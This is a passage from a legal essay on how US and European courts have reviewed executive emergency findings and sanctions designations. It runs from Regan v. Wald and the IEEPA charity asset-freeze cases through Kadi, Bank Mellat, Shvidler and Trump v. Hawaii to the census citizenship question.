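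Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting for four justices, showed how loosely the executive had used the word "emergency". At a hearing in 1977, Representative Jonathan Bingham had asked a State Department official, Julius Katz, which national emergency then justified using TWEA. Katz named the one President Truman had declared in 1950 over the threat of Communist aggression. "Are you serious?" Bingham asked, and Katz confirmed that the emergency had never ended. Blackmun called TWEA a "one-way ratchet", because Presidents gained power by declaring an emergency and were slow to give it up when the danger passed.

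Blackmun thought Congress had meant to stop this, and that it had preserved only the controls already in place. His best evidence was that a House subcommittee had deleted from the draft a paragraph that would have let Presidents use additional TWEA powers against the same countries. On his reading, a President who wanted new limits on travel had to follow IEEPA's procedures, which meant declaring a new emergency and explaining it to Congress. But he did not propose that judges check whether the explanation was true. Even if he had won a fifth vote, the travellers would have gained a right to a new finding, and Reagan could probably have made one within days.

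### The ruling on Nicaragua

In May 1985 Reagan found that the "policies and actions" of Nicaragua's government were an unusual and extraordinary threat, and he banned nearly all trade with the country. In his message to Congress he cited Nicaragua's attempts to subvert its neighbours, its military build-up and its ties to Cuba and the Soviet Union. He added that many members of Congress, including opponents of his Nicaragua policy, had called for economic sanctions.

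The embargo hurt some small American businesses. Joseph Sholkin, who owned two plastics companies in Massachusetts, had shipped ten moulds to a state-owned factory in Nicaragua in return for half the profits on what it made with them. The Thanksgiving Coffee Company of California had arranged to buy 37,500 pounds of Nicaraguan coffee beans a month for three months. The businesses and their owners sued, arguing among other things that Nicaragua did not pose the kind of threat IEEPA describes.

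The trial judge, Garrity, refused to consider whether Nicaragua was a sufficient threat, ruling in his 1986 *Memorandum of Decision* that this was a political question. He saw no workable standard for deciding whether the threat was more than ordinary, and doubted that a court had the resources or expertise to settle disputed facts about Nicaragua. He thought a judge who tried would end up making foreign policy.

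His point about standards is persuasive for the claim in front of him. The traders disagreed with Reagan about how dangerous Nicaragua's army and Soviet ties were to the United States, not about whether they existed, and a trial is a poor way to measure that danger. The point is much weaker when a challenger says that the event behind the declaration never happened. In the earlier Marlin Survey example, a court would have to decide whether foreign saboteurs or a New Jersey dredging crew broke the undersea cables, and judges hear that sort of question in insurance cases. Garrity's worry about disputed foreign facts would still apply if the government relied on intelligence from abroad, but less strongly, because the cables and the crew are within the court's reach.

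The traders appealed, but the appeals court did not review the part of the ruling on whether the threat was a political question. In *Beacon Products Corp. v. Reagan*, Judge Stephen Breyer (1987) addressed two other arguments, both about Congress's role in ending emergencies, and affirmed the judgment.

Later citations of the case could mislead readers about what the appeals court decided. Go Syfert's *Beacon Prods. Corp. v. Ronald Wilson Reagan*, an online index of later citations, lists a 1992 decision from Louisiana and a 2011 decision from New York. Both cite Garrity for the rule that the finding of a threat is not for courts to review, and both add that the appeals court affirmed. The appeals court did affirm the judgment, so the citations are correct, but a reader who doesn't look up the appeal could easily think that three appellate judges had endorsed a rule they had not considered.

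### How Congress lost its own vote

Garrity did agree to decide the traders' other main claim, which concerned the NEA. When Reagan declared the Nicaragua emergency, the Act still let Congress end one by concurrent resolution. The Supreme Court had already made that provision untenable in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. It held that one house of Congress could not veto a decision that the law had left to the executive, because a one-house vote skips the steps the Constitution requires for legislation. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but, like a one-house veto, does not go to the President.

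The executive had expected this result. On 7 November 1979, three days after the embassy attack, Justice Department lawyers advised that a similar provision in IEEPA was unconstitutional. Even a year after *Chadha*, the Supreme Court listed the concurrent resolution in a footnote to *Regan v. Wald* as a way for Congress to end an emergency, without mentioning the constitutional problem.

The traders argued that the President's power to declare emergencies should fall with the veto, since Congress would not have granted one without the other. Garrity agreed that the veto was invalid, but he removed only the veto and kept the rest of the Act. He reasoned that Presidents had declared emergencies under other statutes long before the NEA, and that without the Act they could do so again with no yearly renewal and no clear way for an emergency to end. He concluded that Congress would have preferred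 a weaker Act to none. His ruling left the President's power in place without the veto, which he called the "most potent component" of Congress's oversight.

Congress made an emergency much harder to end when it switched to joint resolutions in August 1985. With every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ended an emergency under the original Act. Now, if the President vetoes the resolution, overriding him takes 290 representatives and 67 senators.

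By the time the appeal reached Breyer, Reagan had renewed the Nicaragua emergency under the amended Act. Breyer treated the renewal as a new declaration, which made the dispute over the old veto moot. He also compared Reagan's two messages to Congress with IEEPA's reporting requirements and found both complete. He checked that Reagan had given reasons but did not ask whether they were sound. A President who gave Congress no reasons might fail that check, but one who invented a threat would pass it by describing the threat in the report.

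Finally, the traders argued that the emergency had expired because Congress had ignored its duty to meet every six months and consider a vote on ending it. Breyer rejected this too. The NEA ends an emergency if the President fails to renew it, but has no similar provision for inaction by Congress. In 1974 Congress had also dropped a draft provision that would have ended emergencies after six months unless it voted to extend them. Breyer read the six-month rule as giving opponents of an emergency a chance to force a vote, and thought that if nobody had used it, few members probably wanted the emergency to end.

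These rulings weaken one of the oldest arguments for judicial deference. In *Martin v. Mott*, Justice Story relied partly on a watchful Congress to stop a President from abusing emergency powers. After *Chadha*, a majority in both houses can believe that a finding is false and still be unable to end the emergency. Garrity did not address this problem, although in the same decision he left the Nicaragua finding to the "political branches" and struck out Congress's power to act on it alone.

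### Whether these cases close the question

By the mid-1980s the rulings already had a reputation for settling more than they did. A January 1986 Los Angeles Times article, *Invoked Against Nicaragua, Iran and S. Africa*, reported that the Supreme Court had approved IEEPA "in sometimes emphatic terms". Garrity listed *Regan v. Wald* among the Court's decisions on the President's IEEPA powers, even though the majority had upheld the Cuba limits under TWEA. A court can approve a statute, or the measures a President takes under it, without deciding that nobody may question whether he met its conditions.

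Only Judge Garrity held that a court cannot review an IEEPA finding, and one trial judge's decision does not bind another. The Supreme Court assumed that an emergency existed in *Dames & Moore* because the firm did not contest it, and in *Regan v. Wald* it upheld limits that did not require a new emergency declaration. Courts do not ordinarily treat a point as decided if nobody argued it.

The government could reasonably reply that *Regan v. Wald* favours deference. When the travellers in that case said there was no emergency, five justices answered with a broad statement about keeping judges out of foreign relations. A trial judge later ruling on an IEEPA finding would take that as a strong hint to defer, whatever statute was involved. But Rehnquist wrote "largely immune" rather than wholly immune, and he was answering people who objected that a hostile relationship was not hostile enough.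 None of the challengers in these three cases offered evidence that the President had made up the facts or was using a foreign threat as cover for punishing someone at home.

A judge who wanted to hear Marlin's evidence about the cables could therefore do so without contradicting the Supreme Court. But she would have to rely on the earlier cases about the Texas oil wells and the Chastleton's rents, and explain why cases about domestic emergencies should govern an emergency that the President had declared to be foreign.

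## 2001 to 2015: freezing the assets of named persons

On 23 September 2001, twelve days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency over foreign terrorism and ordered new asset freezes. The charities that later sued over his order argued that the government was wrong about them and did not dispute the emergency itself. For the next decade, American courts therefore mostly reviewed findings that a particular person or organization belonged on the sanctions list. OFAC usually made those findings, so courts could review them under the APA.

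### Freezing first and investigating later

Bush's Executive Order 13224 named 27 people and groups in an annex and let the Treasury add more. The Treasury could list anyone whom a listed person owned or controlled, anyone who acted for a listed person, and anyone who gave terrorists money, goods or services. It could also list anyone "otherwise associated" with a listed person. A federal court in California held in 2006 that this phrase was unconstitutional, and the Treasury then defined it more narrowly. One listing could support another, so the Treasury might list a charity because a listed person sat on its board.

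In October 2001 Congress amended section 1702 of IEEPA to let the government block property "during the pendency of an investigation". Under the order alone, OFAC had to decide that someone met the criteria before it froze their property, but the amendment let it freeze the property first and decide later whether the owner belonged on the list. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio explained in *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009) that this kind of freeze has all the effects of a designation and can last indefinitely, although the Treasury only has to assert that it is investigating.

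In the undersea cable example, OFAC could use this power to freeze Marlin Survey's account without concluding that the firm had helped any saboteurs. Marlin would have trouble finding a claim to disprove, because the freeze would be based on the existence of an investigation, which begins as soon as an official opens a file.

### Global Relief

The Treasury used the new power on 14 December 2001 against the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad, including Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. It froze all the foundation's assets, which effectively closed it down. Federal agents searched the charity's headquarters at the same time, and the Treasury planned to use what they found to decide whether to extend the freeze.

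In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill* (2002), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused the charity's request for an injunction on 11 June, six months after the freeze. The judge had examined the government's application for the search under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. According to Georgetown Law, he found that the application gave probable cause to believe the charity and its director were agents of a foreign power.

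On appeal the charity argued mainly that no foreigner had an "interest" in its accounts, as IEEPA requires, because it was an American corporation and owned everything in them. Judge Easterbrook (2002), in *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill*, replied that the word covers people who benefit from property as well as its legal owners. Otherwise, he wrote, Osama bin Laden could have protected his money by putting it in an Illinois trust run by an American bank. Global Relief spent its funds on people abroad, which was enough to give them an interest. The requirement therefore protects domestic money less than it seems to, because an American organization can meet it by helping foreigners.

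Easterbrook also allowed the government to show its classified evidence to the judge alone. He found no right to a hearing before the freeze, because a warning would let the money leave the country. If the freeze was invalid, the charity could seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, though it might have shut down by then.

OFAC designated Global Relief in October 2002, shortly before the appeal hearing, and the government then argued that the appeal was moot. Easterbrook disagreed, because some of the charity's arguments would have defeated any freeze. But he accepted that the evidence the Treasury had held in December 2001 no longer mattered. An agency can therefore freeze accounts on thin evidence, collect more, and replace the first order before an appeals court reviews it.

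The appeals court ruled a year after the freeze but left the trial court to decide "expeditiously", from OFAC's file, whether Global Relief had supported terrorism. The money stayed frozen in the meantime. The New York Sun, in *Newspapers Cleared in Libel Case*, later described the charity as defunct and said its court challenges had still not succeeded.

### Holy Land

The Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development, a Texas group that called itself the largest Muslim charity in the United States, did get a ruling on the evidence. OFAC designated it in December 2001 as a fundraiser for the Palestinian group Hamas and blocked all its assets. The charity sued and attached exhibits meant to show it had no link to Hamas. OFAC reopened its file, added new evidence, gave the charity 31 days to respond, and designated it again in May 2002.

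In August 2002, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the designation in *Holy Land Found. for Relief and Dev. v. Ashcroft*. It found that the charity had financial ties to Hamas going back to 1989, that its leaders had met Hamas leaders, and that it had funded Hamas-controlled charities and supported the families of Hamas "martyrs" and prisoners. FBI informants had also reported that the charity funded Hamas. The judge excluded additional exhibits that the charity offered in court because OFAC had not had them when it made its decision.

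In June 2003, eighteen months after the freeze, Judge Sentelle affirmed the ruling against the charity in *Holy Land Foundation for Relief and Development v. Ashcroft*. He described the arbitrary-and-capricious standard as "highly deferential" and held that OFAC could rely on hearsay, second-hand statements whose makers the charity could not question. He also accepted classified evidence that the charity had never seen, and concluded that the second designation had corrected any unfairness in the procedure for the first.

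In a case under a similar law on foreign terrorist groups, the D.C. Circuit (1999) noted that the government could act on press stories, internet material and third-hand accounts, and that the file might "consist of little else". The judges said they could not begin their opinion by stating the facts, as appellate judges usually do.

The trial judge in *Holy Land* had also made a serious procedural mistake. She dismissed the charity's constitutional claims because the record linked it to Hamas, at a stage when a court must assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true. Sentelle agreed that she should have let the charity offer more evidence first, but he still ruled for the government because the evidence against the charity was "incontrovertible", particularly the classified part, and nothing it had submitted could have changed the result.

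He may well have been right about Holy Land. According to the Charity & Security Network, prosecutors indicted the foundation in 2004, and a federal appeals court affirmed the convictions of individual defendants in *U.S. v. El Mezain* (2012). A criminal jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, so deferential review had not upheld an obvious error. But a judge who reads only the government's file, part of it in secret, may be just as confident in a finding against an innocent charity.

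### KindHearts

Khaled Smaili founded KindHearts in Toledo, Ohio, in January 2002, after the government had shut down several Muslim charities. KindHearts said it asked the Treasury for guidance and followed the department's voluntary rules for charities. On 19 February 2006, OFAC froze KindHearts' assets, including about $1 million in bank accounts, pending an investigation. The Treasury said the same day that KindHearts had been founded to replace Holy Land and Global Relief, and that the charity's officials had coordinated with Hamas leaders.

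KindHearts' lawyer protested in April. OFAC first acknowledged his letter in May 2007, when it told KindHearts that it had provisionally decided to designate the charity. OFAC enclosed 35 unclassified documents and a three-page summary of the classified evidence, but did not explain the charges. In June KindHearts sent 28 pages of guesses about what OFAC might suspect, with 1,369 pages of supporting evidence. OFAC later said that it had "misplaced" these documents. For more than two years OFAC refused to let the charity pay its lawyers from its own frozen money. It then allowed up to $7,000 each for two lawyers at the administrative stage, and up to another $7,000 each for a trial.

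KindHearts sued in 2008. In August 2009, three and a half years after the freeze, Judge James Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled that the government had violated its rights. He held that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, and that OFAC should have obtained a warrant based on probable cause. He also found that OFAC had failed to tell KindHearts what it was accused of and had arbitrarily limited its legal fees. But Carr let OFAC keep the power to freeze assets during an investigation. The docket summary in Justia's *Kindhearts For Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. vs. Paulsen. et al* records that he dismissed the claim that such freezes always violate due process.

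In his remedy order, *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2010), Carr let the government try to show that it had had probable cause to freeze KindHearts' assets in 2006, although the charity had expected to get its money back. If the government succeeded, it could keep the assets frozen while OFAC finished the case. Carr borrowed this solution from forfeiture law, where the government may sometimes keep property that it took without a proper hearing if it later proves its grounds. He also worried about interfering with the President's control of foreign affairs. Yet in the same order he wrote that OFAC could block assets for any length of time "on virtually any level of suspicion".

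Carr was tougher about the missing notice. The government argued that the failure had done no harm, because better notice would not have changed the facts. He required the government to prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, and it could not, since KindHearts still did not know which facts to rebut. He proposed to meet government lawyers privately and decide what KindHearts needed to know. The government would then declassify or summarize that evidence or, if neither was enough, show it to a KindHearts lawyer who had a security clearance.

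The parties settled before any court decided whether KindHearts had funded Hamas. In May 2012 the ACLU, which helped represent KindHearts, announced that the government would remove the charity from its list (*Government Settles Charity's Lawsuit Over Unconstitutional Terrorism Probe*). The ACLU called it the first time a lawsuit had led the government to delist an organization with frozen assets and let it distribute them. Under the Treasury's terms, quoted in The Muslim Observer's *Charity Taken Off Suspected Terrorist List*, KindHearts would pay its creditors, give the rest to three established aid organizations, and dissolve.

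### Al Haramain

The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation of Oregon had less money at stake. OFAC froze its assets pending investigation in February 2004, a day after agents searched its office in Ashland. The government put the amount at about $20,310, while the charity counted another $440,000 from the sale of its building. The dispute centred on a donation of more than $150,000 that the charity had sent in 2000 to a much larger Saudi charity of the same name. The Oregon charity said the money was for refugees in Chechnya, while the government said it had gone to Islamist fighters.

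OFAC did not explain its suspicions when it imposed the freeze. It specifically asked only for a copy of a Koran that the charity had distributed to prisoners, so the charity defended its distribution of Korans, which turned out to be irrelevant. OFAC designated the charity that September. The charity asked for reconsideration early in 2005, got no answer, and sued in August 2007. OFAC responded in February 2008 with a new designation that gave three reasons: control by Aqeel Al-Aqil, control by Soliman Al-Buthe (both listed individuals), and the charity's support for terrorists as a branch of the Saudi organization.

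The appeals court ruled in September 2011 and amended its opinion in February 2012, eight years after the freeze. Judge Graber (2012), in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury*, found no evidence for the first reason, because Al-Aqil had left the board almost a year before OFAC acted. But the other two reasons were enough to sustain the designation. Al-Buthe was still a director, and the charity could not argue that OFAC had been wrong to list him, since he had not joined the lawsuit. Graber acknowledged that the unclassified evidence for the branch-office theory was "not overwhelming", but she described the court's review as "extremely deferential", and the classified file removed her remaining doubts.

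Graber was much less deferential about procedure. OFAC waited seven months to give any reasons, and then gave only one of the three, in a press release. It also made no effort to soften the effect of using secret evidence. Graber thought that providing an unclassified summary or letting a security-cleared lawyer see the evidence would have burdened OFAC little and might have exposed simple mistakes. OFAC objected to the workload but did not claim that either step would endanger national security.

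The charity gained little from this. The appeals court held that the notice failures were harmless, and the trial court had already reasoned that the charity could not have avoided the new designation even with proper notice. The appeals court also held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before the original freeze, but left the remedy to the trial court. The U.S. Department of Justice (2012) told Congress in a letter that it would not appeal to the Supreme Court, partly because it was unclear whether the charity would get any relief on the warrant claim.

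The warrant ruling could help someone disputing an emergency, because a judge would see the evidence early. But Graber limited it to an American organization that OFAC itself had designated, and did not decide whether a President needs a warrant when he names the target in his own order.

Graber also wrote that courts owe "unique deference" to the executive's finding of an unusual and extraordinary threat. The charity had not challenged that finding, so she did not have to decide whether courts could review it. But she relied on the declared emergency when she weighed the charity's rights. An earlier case had treated the use of secret evidence as presumptively unconstitutional except in extraordinary circumstances, and she held that fighting terrorism during a declared emergency was such a circumstance. A false declaration could therefore weaken a person's case even if they challenge only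 the designation.

### Kadi

European judges were asking the government for more evidence by then. In October 2001 a United Nations Security Council committee had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden's network. UN members must freeze the assets of people on that list, and the European Union did so within days. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence. An EU court dismissed his first challenge in 2005 because it thought it had almost no power to question a measure that the Security Council required.

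The EU Court of Justice reversed that decision in its 2008 *Kadi* judgment. It held that EU courts must in principle fully review whether an EU measure respects fundamental rights, even when the measure carries out a UN resolution. The EU had not told Kadi why he was listed or given him a chance to respond, so a court could not tell whether he belonged on the list. The judges annulled the freeze as it applied to him but kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

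The European Commission, the EU's executive, obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi for comment, and listed him again before the three months were up. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2013. It held that once a listed person disputes the reasons, the authorities must show that at least one of them has a solid enough factual basis. Most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough to answer, but the Commission had no evidence to support them once he denied them.

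Even so, Kadi's assets in Europe stayed frozen for eleven years, until the UN removed him from its list in 2012. The court twice found the EU's measures unlawful, but both times the ruling had no practical effect until someone else made a decision or a grace period expired.

OFAC had also frozen his American assets in October 2001. A federal judge in Washington upheld that freeze in 2012 under the APA, and OFAC did not lift it until 2014. The American and EU courts reached opposite results, but they were reviewing different records. OFAC had compiled its own, while the Commission was defending a decision that it had largely copied from the UN.

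### Bank Mellat and Shvidler

The UK Supreme Court addressed a different weakness in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered financial firms in the UK to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because the bank might help finance Iran's nuclear programme. The order excluded the bank from the London market without freezing its assets. Two lower courts upheld the order.

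A divided Supreme Court struck down the order against Bank Mellat in June 2013. Lord Sumption, for the majority, accepted that nuclear proliferation was a grave danger and that ministers needed wide discretion in dealing with it, but he objected to the choice of target. The Treasury essentially argued that an international bank may handle payments for companies in a weapons programme, perhaps without knowing it. That was equally true of other Iranian banks, which the Treasury had left alone. The majority found no rational reason to single out Bank Mellat and thought the harm to the bank was out of proportion to any benefit. It also held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order.

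The same court was far more deferential in *Shvidler* (2025). In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the British government froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen. It cited his association with the oligarch Roman Abramovich and his former seat on the board of Evraz, a steel and mining company. He argued that freezing his money would not change Russian policy.

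In July 2025, the justices upheld the freeze by four votes to one. The majority judged it as part of the whole sanctions programme, which puts pressure on Russia through its combined effect, so they did not require proof that this freeze alone would achieve anything measurable. They also left ministers wide discretion to judge what would work. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the expected benefits far too speculative to justify such a severe restriction on a British citizen.

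### Why the results differed

The standard of review partly explains these different results. The American judges asked only whether OFAC's file could reasonably support its decision. The judges in *Kadi* asked whether the allegations had been substantiated, and those in *Bank Mellat* asked whether the measure made sense and was worth the harm. But the British court applied this last test, proportionality, in both *Bank Mellat* and *Shvidler*, and the government lost the first case and won the second. The outcome therefore depends less on which test judges use than on how much of the government's reasoning they are willing to accept when applying it.

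Access to secret evidence also differed. British courts can appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who argues for the excluded person but generally cannot discuss the secret material with that person after reading it. In the United States, Carr and Graber accepted that the government might have to allow a cleared lawyer in a particular case. Holy Land had no one on its side who could read the classified file that Sentelle found persuasive. Still, cleared lawyers probably did not decide either of the European victories. The UK Supreme Court held a secret session in *Bank Mellat* and concluded that the closed material did not affect the outcome, and in *Kadi* the Commission produced no secret evidence.

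The burden of proof seems to have mattered more. Sentelle faulted Holy Land for failing to show that the government's evidence was false or that its ties to Hamas had ended. The Court of Justice put the burden on the authorities, so Kadi won when they had only allegations. If Marlin Survey's file contained only a claim that "the survey boat" had met foreign agents, European officials would have to support the claim or lose. An American judge applying the APA could also reject a bare assertion, but might uphold the designation on the basis of an informant's second-hand report.

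None of these courts asked whether the underlying threat was real. A judge following *Bank Mellat* could ask why the government froze Marlin, a small mapping firm, but not larger firms that sold the same maps, and could free Marlin's account without deciding who broke the cables. That argument works only against a selective freeze. If the government froze every foreign-owned mapping company, Marlin could not say it had been singled out, and under the reasoning in *Shvidler* the government would not have to show that freezing Marlin in particular did any good.

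## 2017 to 2021: Trump v. Hawaii and proof of pretext

The charities and businessmen who fought asset freezes after 2001 mostly argued that the government had its facts wrong. During Donald Trump's first term, challengers more often accused the government of hiding its real reasons. They had better evidence than such challengers usually get, because Trump announced many of his aims in public and one of his cabinet secretaries left a long record of emails. The challengers who had the emails won in the Supreme Court, while those who relied mainly on Trump's public statements lost.

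### Three versions of the entry ban

On 27 January 2017, a week after taking office, Trump suspended entry for 90 days for nationals of Iran, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. A federal judge in Washington State blocked the order within days. In March Trump replaced it with a second 90-day order, which left out Iraq and allowed waivers. Courts in Hawaii and Maryland blocked the second order. The Supreme Court let most of it take effect in June, but it expired before the justices could rule on it.

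The third version, a proclamation of 24 September 2017, had no end date and restricted entry from Chad, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Somalia, Syria, Venezuela and Yemen. It was based on a review started under the earlier orders. The Department of Homeland Security worked with the State Department and the intelligence agencies to set a baseline for judging whether each foreign government issued reliable passports and shared information about criminals and suspected terrorists, and whether the country posed other security risks. The department found 16 countries deficient and another 31 close to it. After 50 days of diplomatic pressure, eight still fell short. The acting secretary recommended restrictions on seven of them, leaving out Iraq because it was a close partner against terrorism. She also recommended restrictions on Somalia, which broadly met the standard for sharing information but had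 a large terrorist presence.

Trump relied mainly on section 1182(f) of the immigration laws, which lets a President suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" without declaring an emergency. He can do so whenever he "finds" that their entry "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States".

The State of Hawaii sued, together with a Muslim association and three people whose relatives in Iran, Syria and Yemen were applying for visas. They argued that Trump's findings did not satisfy the statute, and that the vetting of travellers was a pretext for keeping out Muslims, which would violate the First Amendment's Establishment Clause. That clause forbids the government to favour or disfavour a religion.

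The challengers had a lot of evidence about motive. As a candidate, Trump had called for "a total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States", and the statement stayed on his campaign website until May 2017. He had also said "Islam hates us". One of his advisers said on television that Trump had first called the plan a "Muslim ban" and then asked him for "the right way to do it legally". After issuing the second order, Trump complained that it was "watered down" and said he wanted a tougher one.

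### Whether the finding was good enough

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld the third version of the travel ban by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the statute, which he said "exudes deference to the President in every clause". Its only precondition was that the President find that entry would be detrimental to US interests, and Trump had done so. Roberts doubted that the President had to explain the finding in enough detail for a court to review it. He assumed that some review was allowed, and said that Trump's 12-page proclamation would pass it easily. President Clinton had justified a similar order in one sentence and President Reagan in five.

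The challengers argued that section 1182(f) was meant only for emergencies, because the wartime laws it was based on were limited to emergencies. Roberts replied that Congress dropped that requirement in 1952. He wrote that Congress knows how to say so when it wants a power to depend on "the President's finding of an exigency or crisis", and cited sections 1701 and 1702 of IEEPA among his examples.

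Both sides in a freeze case could quote this remark. A challenger would say that IEEPA contains a real precondition that the entry statute lacks, so the deference in *Trump v. Hawaii* does not apply to IEEPA. The government would point out that Roberts called the condition a finding by the President. That weakens the argument that section 1701 requires an actual threat, whatever the President believes. The remark was an aside in an immigration case and is not binding, but it helps the government slightly more than the challenger.

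### Why the President's words did not decide the case

Roberts accepted that the three individuals could sue because the ban kept them apart from their relatives. He quoted several of Trump's statements and did not defend them. He wrote that the Court had to decide how much weight to give the statements when reviewing a facially neutral order on national security.

In an ordinary case about religion, such as a dispute over a courthouse display, judges ask what a reasonable observer would take the government's purpose to be, and public statements can settle the question. Roberts thought decisions about which foreigners may enter called for a looser test, and he took one from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). In that case, the government had refused entry to a Belgian Marxist due to speak at Stanford University, and professors who wanted to hear him sued. The Court held that if the government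 gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for an exclusion, judges will not look behind it.

That rule would have ended the case, because the proclamation gave a legitimate reason on its face. But the government's lawyer had suggested at the hearing that the Court might look beyond that reason. Roberts therefore assumed, without deciding, that the Court could apply rational-basis review and consider evidence outside the proclamation.

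The concession made little difference, because a policy passes that test if it has a plausible lawful reason, even when there is also evidence of an unlawful one. The Court could have relied on Trump's statements to strike down the ban only if nothing except hostility to Muslims could explain it. Roberts noted that policies rarely fail that test. One of his examples of a failure was a city's requirement of a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities but not for fraternity houses or hospitals.

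Roberts then listed reasons to think the ban had a lawful purpose. Its text did not mention religion, and several agencies had worked on the review behind it. It covered 8 per cent of the world's Muslims, in countries that Congress or earlier administrations had already marked as security risks. Three Muslim-majority countries had come off the list since January 2017, many travellers could still get temporary visas, and anyone could apply for a waiver. Roberts cited *Regan v. Wald*, the Cuban travel case, in saying that the executive should judge whether the ban would make the country safer.

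The first order lacked most of these features. Officials added them while courts were blocking the earlier versions, and according to the adviser, the President had asked for a lawful way to do what he wanted. Additions like these help an order survive rational-basis review. A President who wanted to freeze a critic's money could first order a review of foreign risks in the critic's industry, then cite the resulting report as the independent reason for the freeze.

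The American Constitution Society's *Trump v. Hawaii and the Future of Presidential Power over Immigration* calls the Court's test "novel and toothless". That is a little overstated, because an order that named a religion would probably fail the test, and one issued without a prior review would be harder to defend. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a lower court might still consider whether the ban was "inexplicable by anything but animus", though he warned against prying into foreign affairs. Justice Clarence Thomas thought section 1182(f) set no limits that a court could enforce.

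### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have applied the reasonable-observer test, under which courts consider a policy's history. She thought the majority had told less than half of that history. In July 2016, Trump said he was now talking about territory because people were so upset when he used the word "Muslim". When he signed the first order, he read out its title, which was about protecting the nation from foreign terrorists, and added, "We all know what that means." A senior adviser promised that the second order would have "the same basic policy outcome" as the first. Sotomayor thought these remarks tied the campaign promise to each version of the ban, and that any reasonable observer would see hostility to Muslims as the ban's main purpose.

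The government said Trump had disavowed the idea of a Muslim ban. Its best evidence was a January 2017 interview in which he denied that the first order was "the Muslim ban". Sotomayor pointed out that the original pledge was still on his website four months later.

She thought the ban should fail even under rational-basis review, and she went through the majority's reasons for upholding it:

- North Korea and Venezuela made the list look less focused on Muslims, but an earlier order already kept out North Koreans, and the ban reached only a few Venezuelan officials and their families.
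- The government would not release the report from its worldwide review, even with parts blacked out. Other litigation had revealed that it was 17 pages long, which seemed very short for a study of every country's vetting.
- Congress had already dealt with the problem. Applicants must prove who they are and sit for an interview, and the law excludes anyone involved in terrorism. The government had not identified a danger that these rules missed.
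- The ban did not match its stated aim. It refused immigrant visas to infants, about whom there is little to know, while letting many adults from the same countries come on temporary visas.
- Waivers seemed to be extremely rare.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, focused on the waivers in a separate dissent. A consular official had sworn in another case that he and his colleagues were not allowed to grant them and that the process was "window dressing". Breyer wanted the trial court to find out whether this was true, because a working waiver system would suggest that security was the real concern. If he had to decide without that inquiry, he would have struck the ban down.

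Sotomayor compared the case with *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which upheld an order removing Japanese Americans from their homes. In both cases, she argued, the government had cited a vague security threat and withheld its own agencies' assessments of it, and the Court had deferred. "Deference is different from unquestioning acceptance," she wrote. Roberts called the comparison "wholly inapt" because the wartime order had openly singled out American citizens by race. He also declared *Korematsu* wrong.

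Sotomayor had a much stronger factual case about the President's motive, and Roberts hardly disputed it. He answered that the page count revealed little about the quality of the review, and that she had cited no precedent for applying the reasonable-observer test to national security. In the same footnote he objected to using the test for "immigration policies, diplomatic sanctions, and military actions". A government lawyer defending an asset freeze would certainly quote the reference to diplomatic sanctions.

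### The census question

A year and a day later, Roberts wrote another opinion about a reason that looked false, and this time the government lost.

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to get better data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Census officials had predicted that the question would discourage some non-citizens from replying and make the count less accurate. A group of states, cities and immigrant organizations sued in New York under the APA.

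A challenger under the APA can obtain evidence from outside the agency's own file in two ways. One is to show that the file is incomplete, in which case the agency must add whatever else it considered. The other is to make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", which under *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) lets a court question the officials themselves. The National Law Review's *Going Beyond* reports that every federal circuit recognizes this bad-faith exception, but that the overwhelming majority of courts have declined to use it.

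The government accidentally helped the challengers in June 2018 when, at the Justice Department's urging, it added a second memo from Ross to the file. Ross now said he had been thinking about the question since early 2017 and had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request. Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the challengers that there must be more documents about that earlier period, and the government eventually added over 12,000 pages.

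Furman also allowed the challengers to question officials. In July 2018, he found a strong showing of pretext or bad faith but put off deciding how far he could rely on the new evidence, according to a later order in the Southern District of New York's *State Of New York et al v. United States Department of Commerce* (2018). The government asked the Supreme Court to stop the questioning. The Court's order in *In re Dep't of Commerce* (2018) blocked Ross's deposition but let the others go ahead, including that of a senior Justice Department official. Justice Neil Gorsuch would have stopped them all.

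The extra documents were damaging because they showed that Ross had started work on the question within a week of taking office, with no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director had first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration section to request the data. Commerce then turned to the lawyers who enforce the Voting Rights Act, who seemed more eager to help Commerce than to get the information.

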